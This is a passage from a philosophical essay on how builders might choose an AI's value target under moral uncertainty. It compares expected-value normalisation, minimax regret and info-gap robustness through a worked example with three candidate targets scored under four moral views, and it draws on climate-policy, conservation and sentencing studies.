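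Both normalisation methods depend on which options are in the table. Suppose the builders add a fourth target, an AI devoted entirely to animals, future people and digital minds, which scores 20, 40, 25 and 90 under views A to D. The range under view D grows from 15 points to 75, so the normalised gaps between the first three targets shrink under that view. The averages after range normalisation are then 0.30 for Unified, 0.48 for Federated, 0.32 for Individualist and 0.25 for the new target. The new target comes last, but adding it makes Federated win. The same happens with variance normalisation. The unscaled averages for the first three targets don't change.

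### Choices that follow moral progress

Johan Gustafsson once defended following the most probable theory, a rule that needs no comparisons between theories. His *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) argues against that rule and against others that avoid such comparisons, including both kinds of normalisation.

In his main example, someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. They are about to learn of a new argument that will favour one of them, but do not know which. The news will also determine which choice they face. Suppose it will raise their credence in the favoured theory to 0.6:

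| News | Option | Score under theory 1 | Score under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Favours theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Favours theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Favours theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, either kind of normalisation makes the difference in value between them the same size under both theories. The option that is better under the more probable theory then always has the higher expected value, so the person chooses the bold option whatever the news is.

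If theory 1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the news will favour it. Always being bold is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always being safe is worth 4. The figures are the same if theory 2 is true. So the person follows a plan they can see in advance is worse whichever theory is true. The argument requires no comparison of points between theories, because each average assumes that one theory is true.

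The news affects which options are available in this case, which may seem strange, but Gustafsson has a longer version where it doesn't. He also considers people who adopt the best plan at the start and stick to it. They would avoid the loss, but only by ignoring later moral evidence. A third response is to normalise over all possible options, so that the scale doesn't change from one choice to the next. But some theories have no best possible option. Under total utilitarianism, for example, there could always be a better world with more happiness, so there is no top score to set at 1.

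The argument matters more if the builders plan to revise the value target as moral knowledge improves than if they choose it only once, because revising it would involve a series of choices like the one Gustafsson describes. But Gustafsson also thinks that most exchange rates between moral theories seem arbitrary. People who agree with him on both points have no good way to calculate an expected value.

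### Ways around comparing theories

In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed leaving theories out of the calculation. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains the idea and favours a generalised form of it. A builder would have credences about how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the reason. With a credence of 0.7 that Federated is worth 60 and 0.3 that it is worth 20, the builder would give it an expected score of 48. The builder would not need to convert points from one theory to another. In practice, though, most people would reach those credences by thinking about moral views, and would still have to decide how much is at stake under each.

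*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* also suggests using ranges for choiceworthiness, much as Chile's latitude is a range. This allows for theories that do not determine exact scores, which is different from being unsure of the right number, since there may be no exact number to find. Suppose that the value of *k*, the exchange rate for view D, is indeterminate between 1 and 5. With equal credences, Federated beats Unified at the lower end and loses to it at the upper end, so neither is definitely better. But Unified beats Individualist throughout the range, so the builders could rule Individualist out. They would learn much less from a theory that provides only a ranking. Representing such a theory fully requires a range without limits, and the rule may then exclude only options that another option dominates, which would leave all three targets in place because none dominates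 another.

The paper doubts that many plausible theories provide only a ranking of options. A theory that merely ranked a $5,000 donation to charity above a $4,999 donation, and both above bombing a school, would leave out that the bombing is *much* worse.

Makins would have people score an option by how much they would want it if they supposed a theory to be true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. All the scores would then be on one person's scale of desire, which avoids the need to compare theories. It would also limit fanaticism, because a person need not want an outcome a million times as much just because it would be a million times as valuable under some theory. This method suits a lottery winner's choice better than the choice of a value target. The builders' wishes would determine how much each moral view counted, and people who wanted different things would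 need another way to combine their scores.

Côté (2023) raises a more fundamental objection in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, proving that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on some reasonable and very minimal accounts of what a moral theory is. On those accounts, more generally, any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. The running example has averages only because its scores are stipulated, and Côté's results give a reason to doubt that real moral theories would supply such scores. They also count against switching to another general rule in the hope of avoiding every difficulty.

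### Moral views that disagree about risk

The scores so far assume that each target's outcome is known. When the outcome is uncertain too, there is more than one way to take the average. *Decision under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) distinguishes *ex-ante* and *ex-post* versions of the expected-value rule, along with hybrids of the two. The ex-ante version scores each gamble as a whole under each moral view, then averages over the views. The ex-post version scores the final outcomes, then averages over both the outcomes and the views.

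Suppose a unified target has an even chance of working, and two moral views each have a credence of 0.5. Under both views, the unified target is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and a federation is certain to be worth 40. The views differ on risk. Under the first, a gamble is worth its average outcome, while under the second it is worth only its worst outcome, because nobody may gamble with everyone's future.

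| | First view | Second view | Ex-ante average | Ex-post average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| **Federated** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Federated scores higher ex ante, and Unified scores higher ex post. The ex-post calculation leaves out the second view's objection to gambling because it only scores outcomes after the gamble is over. This seems a serious omission if attitudes to risk are part of moral disagreement. But the ex-ante calculation lets an extremely cautious view have a large effect on the result. The two calculations agree in this example if a gamble is worth its average outcome under both views. Section 4 used that assumption for view A when it lowered Unified's score from 100 to 75 to allow for a one-in-four chance of failure.

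### Moral credences in AI systems

AI researchers have used moral credences to combine the values of different groups. *Accounting for Context* lists several examples, including a 2017 proposal by Kyle Bogosian for intelligent machines and a 2021 paper by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The method in *Accounting for Context*, mentioned in section 4, can give each action a different set of credences.

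Its main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The room on the left contains insulin that could save many diabetics and is scarce because the country is under blockade. The room on the right contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can deal with the fire in only one of the rooms. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule-based theory that requires it to help people in immediate danger.

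The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which FROBO lacks the time and computing power to predict well. For the left room, the method therefore multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, which gives 0.06. It then rescales the credences to add up to 1, giving about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule-based theory. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because FROBO can easily predict that going there would save the patient.

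Using different credences for different actions can lead FROBO to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, both theories favour the left room, which scores 1 under the first theory and 4 under the second, while the right room scores 0 and 3. FROBO's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when it evaluates the left room, but about 0.13 and 0.87 when it evaluates the right. The weighted average is 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so FROBO chooses the right room.

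*Accounting for Context* defends this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't make FROBO's choice more sensible. A bad forecast is a reason to doubt the left room's score, not to doubt utilitarianism only when considering that room. With the original credences for both rooms, the left room would average 2.2 and the other 1.2, so FROBO would go left. More generally, if the same credences are used for every option, an option can never win when another scores higher under every view. A builder who adjusted credences separately for each value target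 would lose that guarantee.

The credences in this work also stand for the share of people who support each theory. If 60% of a population were utilitarians, the credence in utilitarianism would start at 0.6. That makes the calculation closer to a weighted vote than to a judgement about which view is correct. Popularity may be some evidence that a moral view is true, but a builder's credence in a view could reasonably be far from its share of supporters.

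## Choosing by minimax regret

The *regret* of an option under a moral view is how far its score falls short of the best score that any available option gets under that view. If *c*ⱼ(*a*) is again the score of option *a* under view *j*, its regret is

*R*ⱼ(*a*) = max over *b* of *c*ⱼ(*b*) − *c*ⱼ(*a*),

where *b* covers all the available options. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under view A, for example, the best score is Unified's 100, so Federated, with 60, has a regret of 40.

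| | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 0 | 45 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| **Federated** | 40 | 0 | 40 | 15 | **40** |
| **Individualist** | 80 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 80 |

Federated has the lowest maximum regret by a clear margin. Unified won under maximin, using the same four columns, because Federated scores only 15 under view D. But no target does well under D, so Federated falls at most 15 points short of the best option there. Under maximin, a low score counts against an option even when nothing better was available, which is not the case under minimax regret.

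Dominitz and Manski trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who reviewed Abraham Wald's book on decision theory in 1951 and thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states. Savage later came to believe that sound decisions require personal probabilities, so he listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices in a 1971 preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972).

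Federated would also have won all three versions of the table in section 4. Adding failure E gives it a regret of 5 in the new column, and swapping the two debatable scores under view D doesn't change any option's largest regret. Other columns could change the result, though. If the table had a column for a war between communities, in which Federated scored 0 and Unified did best with 75, Federated's largest regret would be 75 and Unified would win with a largest regret of 70.

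### How ignorance affects the choice

A study of young offenders in Utah shows how far the two rules can diverge. Judges had confined 11% of the boys. Within two years, 23% of the confined boys and 41% of the others had committed no new offence. Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) considers a planner who must treat all the boys alike and assumes nothing about how each would have fared under the other sentence.

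The success rate could be anywhere from 2.5% (23% of 11%) to 91.5% if the planner confines everyone, and from 36.5% to 47.5% if the planner confines nobody. Maximin therefore favours confining nobody. Minimax regret favours confining everyone, because that can do at most 45 points worse than confining nobody (47.5 − 2.5), while confining nobody can do 55 points worse than confining everyone (91.5 − 36.5).

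Confinement wins largely because judges rarely used it, so its best case remains very high. The calculation also omits the harm confinement does to the boys. A builder who included factual uncertainty in the table could give an untested value target the same advantage, because the less anyone knows about a target, the more they might regret passing it over.

### Comparable scales

Minimax regret needs comparable scales, though not credences. A loss of 40 points under view A has to matter as much as a loss of 40 under view C. The scores don't need to share a zero point, because adding the same number to every score under one view leaves the regrets unchanged. Maximin does need a shared zero point, since it would switch from Unified to Federated if every score under view D were 20 points higher.

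Range normalisation, which makes each view's scores run from 0 to 1, removes Federated's lead entirely:

| | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Federated** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| **Individualist** | 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

All three targets tie because the worst option under any view now has a regret of 1, and each target is the worst under some view. Only an option that is never the worst could do better. Variance normalisation gives largest regrets of 2.44, 2.41 and 2.45, so Federated's lead is too small to matter.

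The rule is also vulnerable to views with very high stakes. If *k* is again the exchange rate for view D, Federated's regret under that view is 15*k*, and the rule selects Unified once *k* exceeds about 4.7. In an expected-value calculation, a low enough credence in view D could offset a high *k*. Minimax regret ignores credences, so a view with a one-in-a-million chance of being true has the same influence as one that is almost certainly true, provided both are in the table. Builders who avoid credences therefore still have to decide which views are plausible enough to include.

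### A precedent in climate policy

Researchers have mostly used minimax regret for uncertainty about facts. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) describes its use when a program must decide for someone whose preferences it knows only roughly. Each utility function the person might have takes the place of a state. This resembles a table of moral views, but the possible utility functions all belong to one person, so they are easier to put on one scale.

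The closest precedent for choosing a value target is a study of climate policy. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) treat the *discount rate* as partly a moral question. This rate sets how much less a cost counts the further it lies in the future. A century from now, $100 of damage counts as about 9 cents today at a rate of 7% a year, and about $37 at 1%.

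A standard formula for the rate is

δ = ρ + η*g*,

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how quickly the welfare of later generations loses weight, and η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. Growth is a matter of fact, but ρ and η are moral judgements. The economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1% and called for rapid cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus set it at 3% and favoured slower ones. DeCanio and colleagues argue against settling on any single rate, and instead include every rate from 1% to 7%, in steps of one point.

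#### The method

The study combines those seven rates with six climate models, which differ in how much warming they predict from a given amount of carbon. This gives 42 possible states. For each state, DeCanio and colleagues calculate the path of emission cuts that minimises the discounted sum of the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. Those 42 paths and a policy of doing nothing make up the 43 policies.

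They then calculate how much more each policy would cost in each state than the best policy for that state. They repeat the calculation for nine combinations of assumptions about how expensive the cuts and the damage are.

#### The findings

In all nine cases, the winning policy is based on a 2% discount rate and one of the three climate models that predict the most warming. In seven of the nine, it keeps peak warming below 2°C above the 1900–1910 level whichever climate model is correct. The peak comes 118 to 149 years after the start.

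A low discount rate wins because cutting emissions too little could be a far bigger mistake than cutting them too much, if the future counts nearly as much as the present. With the middle cost assumptions, the winning policy's largest regret is 0.27% of the discounted value of all future world output. With the same climate model, a rate of 1% raises the largest regret to 0.51%, and a rate of 7% raises it to 5.13%.

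Most policies have their largest regrets in states where the 1% rate is correct, because damage over many centuries then counts heavily. If those states are removed from the study's table of regrets, a policy based on 3% has the smallest maximum regret, about 0.13%. The result therefore depends a good deal on the lowest rate the researchers consider reasonable. They wanted to include a rate of zero, but their optimisation problem has no solution at that rate.

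It also depends on measuring every regret as a share of discounted output. That is a sensible common unit for economists who disagree about discounting, but it would not help us compare a lost tradition with a restriction on someone's freedom.

#### The limits

DeCanio and colleagues describe their model as very simple. The planner chooses a path at the start and never revises it, even after learning more about the climate. The costs of emission cuts and damage vary between calculations but are not treated as uncertain within any one of them. The scenarios also assume that people will eventually remove carbon from the air on a scale that remains speculative. DeCanio and colleagues compare only 43 policies, so a compromise between two of these might have a smaller maximum regret than any they tested.

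They also acknowledge that adding up people's welfare is a questionable basis for some choices. Economists sometimes justify a policy by saying that its winners could compensate its losers, but future generations cannot pay anyone today for cutting emissions.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax regret to 100 combinations of climate and economic assumptions. The minimax-regret policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, weighting every combination equally, takes nearly thirty years longer. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The paper mostly leaves aside disagreement about discount rates, so it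 supports the earlier study's caution about climate damage more than its approach to moral disagreement.

#### A rule that people might accept

DeCanio and colleagues suggest that people with incompatible values might all accept minimax regret. If each group believes a different state is the true one, the rule limits how far the chosen policy falls short by any group's standards. Calculating the regrets also lets each group see how every policy looks from its own point of view. They compare this to John Rawls's choice of principles without knowing one's own place in society, although Rawls applied maximin to the distribution of income. They concede that some people may think sharp moral disagreement should be modeled as political conflict rather than as a planner's decision. *The Foundations of Statistics* also includes a group version of the minimax rule and a critique of it.

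In the running example, Federated gives supporters of view B their best available score, but leaves supporters of D 15 points short of theirs and supporters of A and C 40 points short. The compromise looks reasonable here, but minimax regret ignores how many people hold each view, so a handful of people could have as much influence as several billion.

Supporters of view D have a stronger complaint. Their regret is small only because every target on the list is bad by their standards, so their losses barely affect the choice. The same is true for any group without a good option.

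### Manski on superintelligence

Dominitz and Manski's paper on superintelligence, first released in 2025, is mainly about missing data and does not propose choosing an AI's values by minimax regret. In one poll from May 2024, for instance, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, the poll shows only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

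Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI built on current machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions to fill such gaps, but they do not rule out that AI built on a new approach would be.

They find minimax regret appealing because it limits the distance from the best available choice, but they do not call it more intelligent than maximin or expected value. They also take no position on what a decision-maker should value, which they treat as a choice made before the analysis begins. They recommend a realistic list of states, since listing too few means assuming knowledge that nobody has and listing too many means ignoring credible information. This advice is useful for choosing which moral views to include, but it does not determine which views are credible.

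### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose the builders consider a more extreme version of the fourth target from section 5, scoring 10, 10, 10 and 100 under views A to D. The new target comes last, but it raises the best score under view D from 30 to 100, which increases the other targets' regrets under that view by 70 points.

| | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 70 | **70** |
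| **Federated** | **40** | 85 |
| **Individualist** | 80 | 80 |
| **New target** | – | 90 |

Unified now wins, although none of the original scores has changed. The milder version from section 5 would have the same effect.

Removing an option can also change the choice among those that remain. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes Ida, who minimises regret and is indifferent between three of her four possible actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two, so no single preference ranking can describe her choices. For the same reason, a builder who uses minimax regret cannot rank the value targets once and work down the list as some prove impractical.

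*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made to win by adding a suitably designed option. Someone could therefore manipulate the choice by proposing an artificial option. Each of the three targets is best under at least one view, so any of them could be made to win this way. For example, adding a target worth 200 under view C and −50 under the others would make Individualist win. The largest regrets would then be 175 for Unified, 145 for Federated, 105 for Individualist and 150 for the new target.

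Keeping all scores between 0 and 100 prevents this particular manipulation, because Individualist's regret under view A is already 80 and no new target could push Unified's largest regret above 75. The scale still allows the switch from Federated to Unified, which requires only a target that scores more than 85 under view D and has a large regret under some other view.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this feature of the rule in 1954. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski replies that the feature matters only if it leads to worse decisions, and that when the rule selects a single winner, that option is never dominated. If another option scored at least as well under every view, its largest regret would be no higher than the winner's, so it would tie with the winner or beat it. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that such consistency principles cannot be judged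 apart from the context of the choice.

Another reply is that only some added options matter. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker principle, under which adding an option that is never strictly better than every existing one cannot change the choice among the existing options. The new option may itself be chosen. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this principle rules out the *decoy effect*, in which people come to favour a product because the shop has put a clearly worse version beside it.

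In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats these reversals as a sign that the chooser does not know the probabilities. Someone who maximises expected value with fixed credences and scores would never make them.

These replies make the behaviour easier to understand. The new target shows that much more could be done for beings that have no say, so Federated, which had seemed nearly as good as possible under view D, clearly is not. But Federated still trails Unified by the same 15 points under that view, so it is hard to see why this information should count in Unified's favour. Builders who use the rule should at least include only targets that someone could build, and check whether the winner depends on a target that nobody would choose.

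### Splitting the resources

Builders might not have to use one target for everything. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that dividing people between two treatments limits the damage if either treatment turns out to be worse. If *r* is the largest regret from giving everyone treatment 1, and *s* is the largest regret from giving everyone treatment 2, the best share for treatment 2 is

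*r* / (*r* + *s*).

In the Utah case, the planner would leave 45% of the boys unconfined and confine the other 55%. The largest regret would be 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25 percentage points, instead of 45.

The same idea works for three targets if each one's value is proportional to its share of resources. Let *u*, *f* and *i* be the shares for Unified, Federated and Individualist. The regrets are then:

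- View A: 40*f* + 80*i*
- View B: 45*u* + 35*i*
- View C: 70*u* + 40*f*
- View D: 15*f* + 10*i*

The best split makes the first three regrets equal. It gives 64/129 of the resources to Unified, 9/129 to Federated and 56/129 to Individualist, or about 50%, 7% and 43%. Its largest regret is about 37.5, slightly lower than the 40 from using Federated alone.

Federated wins when the builders must choose a single target, but it gets only 7% of the resources when they can split them, because Unified and Individualist make up for each other's weaknesses. Splitting the resources equally between those two also brings the largest regret down to 40.

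The shares are very sensitive to the scores, and the scores are too rough to justify precise shares. If Federated scored five points more under views A and C, the best plan would give it a 100% share, and the largest regret would be 35.

Proportionality is also doubtful, because value targets would affect each other. Their territories could trade, compete or fight, whereas studies of medical treatments usually assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's health. Much of Unified's appeal under view A comes from applying the correct values everywhere, so half the resources might produce much less than half the value. If they produced only a quarter of the value, an equal split between Unified and Individualist would score 25 + 10 = 35 under view A. Its regret would be 65, much worse than Federated's 40.

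Under view B, a language or religion may need a minimum number of people to survive, so a small share could be worth almost nothing. Under view C, proportionality could fail in the other direction, because people might need only modest resources to live by their own values. A small share for Individualist would then achieve most of what it could achieve with all the resources, and splitting would work better than calculated.

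A lottery that selected one target for the whole world, with chances equal to the shares, would avoid conflict between territories and have the same average regrets as the proportional calculation. But the world would still end up with a single target, which might be terrible by some people's standards, and people who morally oppose gambling with everyone's future would object. Splitting the world avoids the gamble, but the parts would need common rules for pollution, migration and defence, so the result would be a kind of federation.

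## Choosing by info-gap robustness

Unlike minimax regret, which ignores credences, info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate of them, as expected value does. It then measures how wrong that estimate can be before a target might fall below an acceptable score. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory, and others have applied it to building design, timber harvesting and container inspection.

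An *info-gap*, as Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, defines it, is the difference between what someone knows and what they need to know to make a reliable decision. Besides a model that gives each option's score, the analysis needs three things:

1. A best estimate of whatever is uncertain.
2. A nested family of departures from that estimate. Each set in the family contains every error up to size *h*, so a larger *h* allows for larger errors. Nobody has to say how likely any of them is.
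3. A required score, *r*.

An option's *robustness* is the largest *h* at which it still scores at least *r* in the worst case.

In the running example, the best estimate can be a credence of 0.25 in each of the four views, and *h* can be the fraction of the total weight that might belong elsewhere. That weight can move to any view. In the worst case for a target, all of it moves to the view under which the target scores lowest, and its average falls to (1 − *h*) × mean + *h* × worst score. Setting this equal to *r* gives

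robustness = (mean − *r*) / (mean − worst score).

With a required score of 45, Federated's robustness is (53.75 − 45) / (53.75 − 15), or about 0.23. Its average stays at 45 or more if up to about 23% of the weight on each other view moves to view D, which would raise the credence in D from 0.25 to about 0.42.

| Required score | Unified | Federated | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | **0.10** | 0 |
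| 45 | 0.16 | **0.23** | 0.05 |
| 35 | **0.58** | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 30 | **0.79** | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Plotting robustness against the required score gives each target a *robustness curve*. The curves for Unified and Federated cross at a required score *r* of about 40.8 and a robustness *h* of 1/3. Federated is more robust for builders who require more than 40.8, and Unified for those who would accept less. Individualist is never the most robust, because both its mean and its worst score are lower than Unified's.

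Ben-Haim proves that in linear models like this one, two robustness curves cross only if the option that looks better on the best estimate is also more sensitive to error. Federated has the higher average, 53.75, but it loses 38.75 points if all the weight moves to its worst view, compared with 23.75 for Unified. Requiring an average of 53.75 would leave Federated with no robustness, because moving any weight to view D would lower its average below that.

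### Opportuneness

Errors in the estimate can also be favourable. An option's *opportuneness* is the smallest *h* at which it could reach some higher score, *w*, that would count as a windfall. A low number is therefore good. In the example, the best case is that all the weight moves to the view under which the target scores highest, so

opportuneness = (*w* − mean) / (best score − mean).

| Windfall score | Unified | Federated | Individualist |
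|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.22 | **0.20** | 0.28 |
| 70 | **0.41** | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 90 | **0.80** | Impossible | 0.90 |

Ben-Haim's *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options of similar robustness. If the builders required a score of 40.8, Unified and Federated would be equally robust, and opportuneness would favour Unified if they hoped to reach 70. But reaching 70 would depend on view A deserving much more credence than the builders gave it, not on events going well, and such an error is an odd thing to hope for when choosing everyone's future.

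### The case for robust satisficing

*Satisficing* means aiming for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. The economist Herbert Simon recommended it to people who lack the time or mental capacity to find the best option. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that when uncertainty is severe, even someone with unlimited mental capacity should choose the option that will be good enough under the widest range of conditions. They call this *robust satisficing*.

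Their main example is a 17-year-old choosing a college. The usual advice is to score each college on factors such as biology teaching and social life, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the student may be wrong about the teaching, how much biology will matter to them in two years, and how being there will feel. Any probabilities for these errors would be largely invented. The student can still see that Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, so Brown would remain acceptable if one of them left. Brown also has good programmes in music and molecular biology if the student's interests change. Much of the student's uncertainty is about their own future values, so the case is closer to choosing a value target than most engineering examples are.

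One objection is that the student must be relying on hidden probabilities, because a professor's departure matters only if it might happen. Schwartz and colleagues reply that counting how many departures each college could withstand doesn't require judging how likely they are. Another objection is that robustness could be added to the sum as one more item, which would turn the method back into maximisation. They reply that the enlarged sum would rest on estimates that could also be wrong, so the student should still check how much error it could tolerate.

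The first reply works for comparing Brown and Swarthmore because Brown can withstand more changes of each kind. It works less well when the options are vulnerable to different changes. Unified is weakest if view C deserves more credence, and Federated is weakest if view D does. Comparing their robustness therefore requires judging how a shift in credence towards C compares with a shift towards D.

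Satisficing also makes most sense where there is a real threshold. Schwartz and colleagues describe an investor who wants $1 million at retirement, and Ben-Haim describes animals that must find enough food to survive until the next day. Many moral views have no such threshold, because any improvement matters under them. Suppose one target scores 46 under every view, while another scores 40 under view D and 100 under each of the other three. With a required score of 45, the first has the highest possible robustness, 1, and the second has 0.89. Choosing by robustness would therefore mean taking the first, which gives up 54 points under each of three views to avoid a shortfall of 5 under the fourth.

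### Setting the required score

The required score can decide the choice between Unified and Federated, so whoever sets it has a great deal of power. It is easier to set in conservation. *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) applied info-gap analysis to a decision table for the Sumatran rhino. The states were four possible causes of its decline, such as poaching and disease, and each score was the chance that a population would survive for 30 years. On the best estimates, captive breeding gave a chance of 19.5% and a new reserve 14%. With the paper's illustrative figures, captive breeding is more robust if managers require a chance above about 7%, and the reserve is if they would accept less. An earlier analysis had also favoured captive breeding, but when people tried it, rhino numbers did not rise, and capturing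 wild rhinos harmed some populations.

People can discuss whether a 7% chance of survival is acceptable, but it is much harder to say what life would be like at an average of 45 points across four moral views. Scoring the present world in the same way, and requiring a value target to do at least as well, could give the number a meaning. That standard would suit people who are content with the present, but it would be very low for animals on factory farms.

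Regan and colleagues say that nobody needs to fix the requirement in advance, because the curves show the robustness available at every level. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a persistent critic of info-gap theory, objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that robust satisficing assumes a "good enough" outcome. He points out that people cannot sensibly decide what is good enough until they know how much robustness they would give up for a higher score. The curves provide this information, but they also let builders who already prefer a target choose a requirement that favours it. For example, builders who want Unified could announce that 35 is enough.

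A target can also have an acceptable average score but a disastrous one under a single view. Federated can meet an average requirement of 45 while scoring only 15 under view D. Setting a separate minimum for each view would prevent this, but the minimums would be hard to satisfy together. If supporters of views B and C each required 55, only Federated would qualify, and no target would qualify if supporters of view D also required just 20.

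When lives and ways of life are at stake, the people who would suffer from a shortfall have the strongest claim to help set the requirement. The builders have a conflict of interest, because a lower requirement makes it easier for them to go ahead. A public body could set the requirement before anyone drew the robustness curves, much as regulators set limits for dam failure. Even then, someone would have to speak for future people and animals, and the body would have to decide how much a small community could demand for its own survival.

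### Maximin under another name

Ben-Haim presented info-gap theory as radically different from earlier theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich (2007) proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that it is a special case of maximin. The decision-maker chooses an option and a distance *h*, and nature then picks the worst state within *h* of the estimate. The payoff is *h* if the option still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Maximising the worst payoff therefore always selects the most robust option, as info-gap theory does.

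Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, accepts that an outside modeller can represent maximin as robust satisficing and vice versa, but argues that the two methods start from different information. Someone using maximin in the ordinary way has to say how large the error could be, whereas a robust satisficer has to say what outcome is acceptable. If the builders think that up to half the weight could be misplaced, Unified's average could fall to 36.9 and Federated's to 34.4, so maximin favours Unified. If they need an average of at least 45, robust satisficing favours Federated, because Federated can tolerate more error before falling short.

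Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but his proof does not make the method useless, and he himself says that relying on maximin is not the flaw. Ben-Haim's distinction is also real, but it matters less for moral credences than for inflation or sea levels. He recommends info-gap analysis when nobody can say how large the error might be, but credences can't go below 0 or above 1, so the largest possible error is known. Builders may also know no more about what score they need than about how wrong they could be.

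### Errors far from the estimate

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis is *local*. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little better than a guess, so there is no reason to examine only the area around it. He proves that an option's robustness stays the same however far the possible errors extend beyond the point where the option first fails. In *Review 2-2022* (2022), he compares robustness to the *radius of stability*, a measure engineers and mathematicians have used since about 1960 for small disturbances to a system.

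He also shows that the results depend heavily on the estimate. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first asset. If both are 20, the most robust plan splits the money equally, and its robustness is nearly twice as high. If the estimate is poor, the investor has no good reason to prefer either plan.

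Ben-Haim replies that small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while large robustness justifies it over a wide area. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. With a required score of 30, Unified's robustness of 0.79 guarantees success for about half of all possible combinations of credences. With a required score of 45, Federated's robustness of 0.23 guarantees it for only about 1%.

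However, a target may also succeed in many cases outside the guaranteed area, and robustness leaves these out. The next table compares each target's robustness with the share of all possible credence combinations for which it meets the requirement, counting every combination equally.

| Required score | Measure | Unified | Federated | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Robustness | 0.16 | **0.23** | 0.05 |
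| 45 | Share of combinations | 53% | **79%** | 49% |
| 35 | Robustness | **0.58** | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 35 | Share of combinations | 86% | **94%** | 77% |
| 30 | Robustness | **0.79** | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 30 | Share of combinations | **98%** | 97% | 89% |

The two measures disagree when the required score is 35. Federated falls short only if the credence in view D is more than a half, while Unified can fall short because of view C, view D or a mixture of the two. Federated therefore has fewer ways to fail, but it is less robust, because robustness measures only the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure, and that distance is shorter for Federated.

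This also limits another of Ben-Haim's defences, that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed. He proves that this holds under certain conditions, so people can sometimes choose the option most likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities. The outcome has to depend on a single uncertain number and rise or fall steadily with it, and the nested sets have to match the unknown probabilities in a particular way. But several credences vary in the running example. If every combination of them were equally likely, Federated would be more likely to succeed at 35, even though Unified is more robust.

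Counting every combination equally is a questionable assumption, and it brings back the kind of probability that info-gap theory tries to avoid. Still, the comparison supports Sniedovich's advice to look at the whole range of possibilities. Ecologists have raised similar concerns. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 1-2022*, quotes a 2013 paper in which Hayes and colleagues warned against using info-gap theory by default, partly because it is sensitive to the initial estimate and because analysts describe possible errors arbitrarily.

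### Estimating credences and measuring distance

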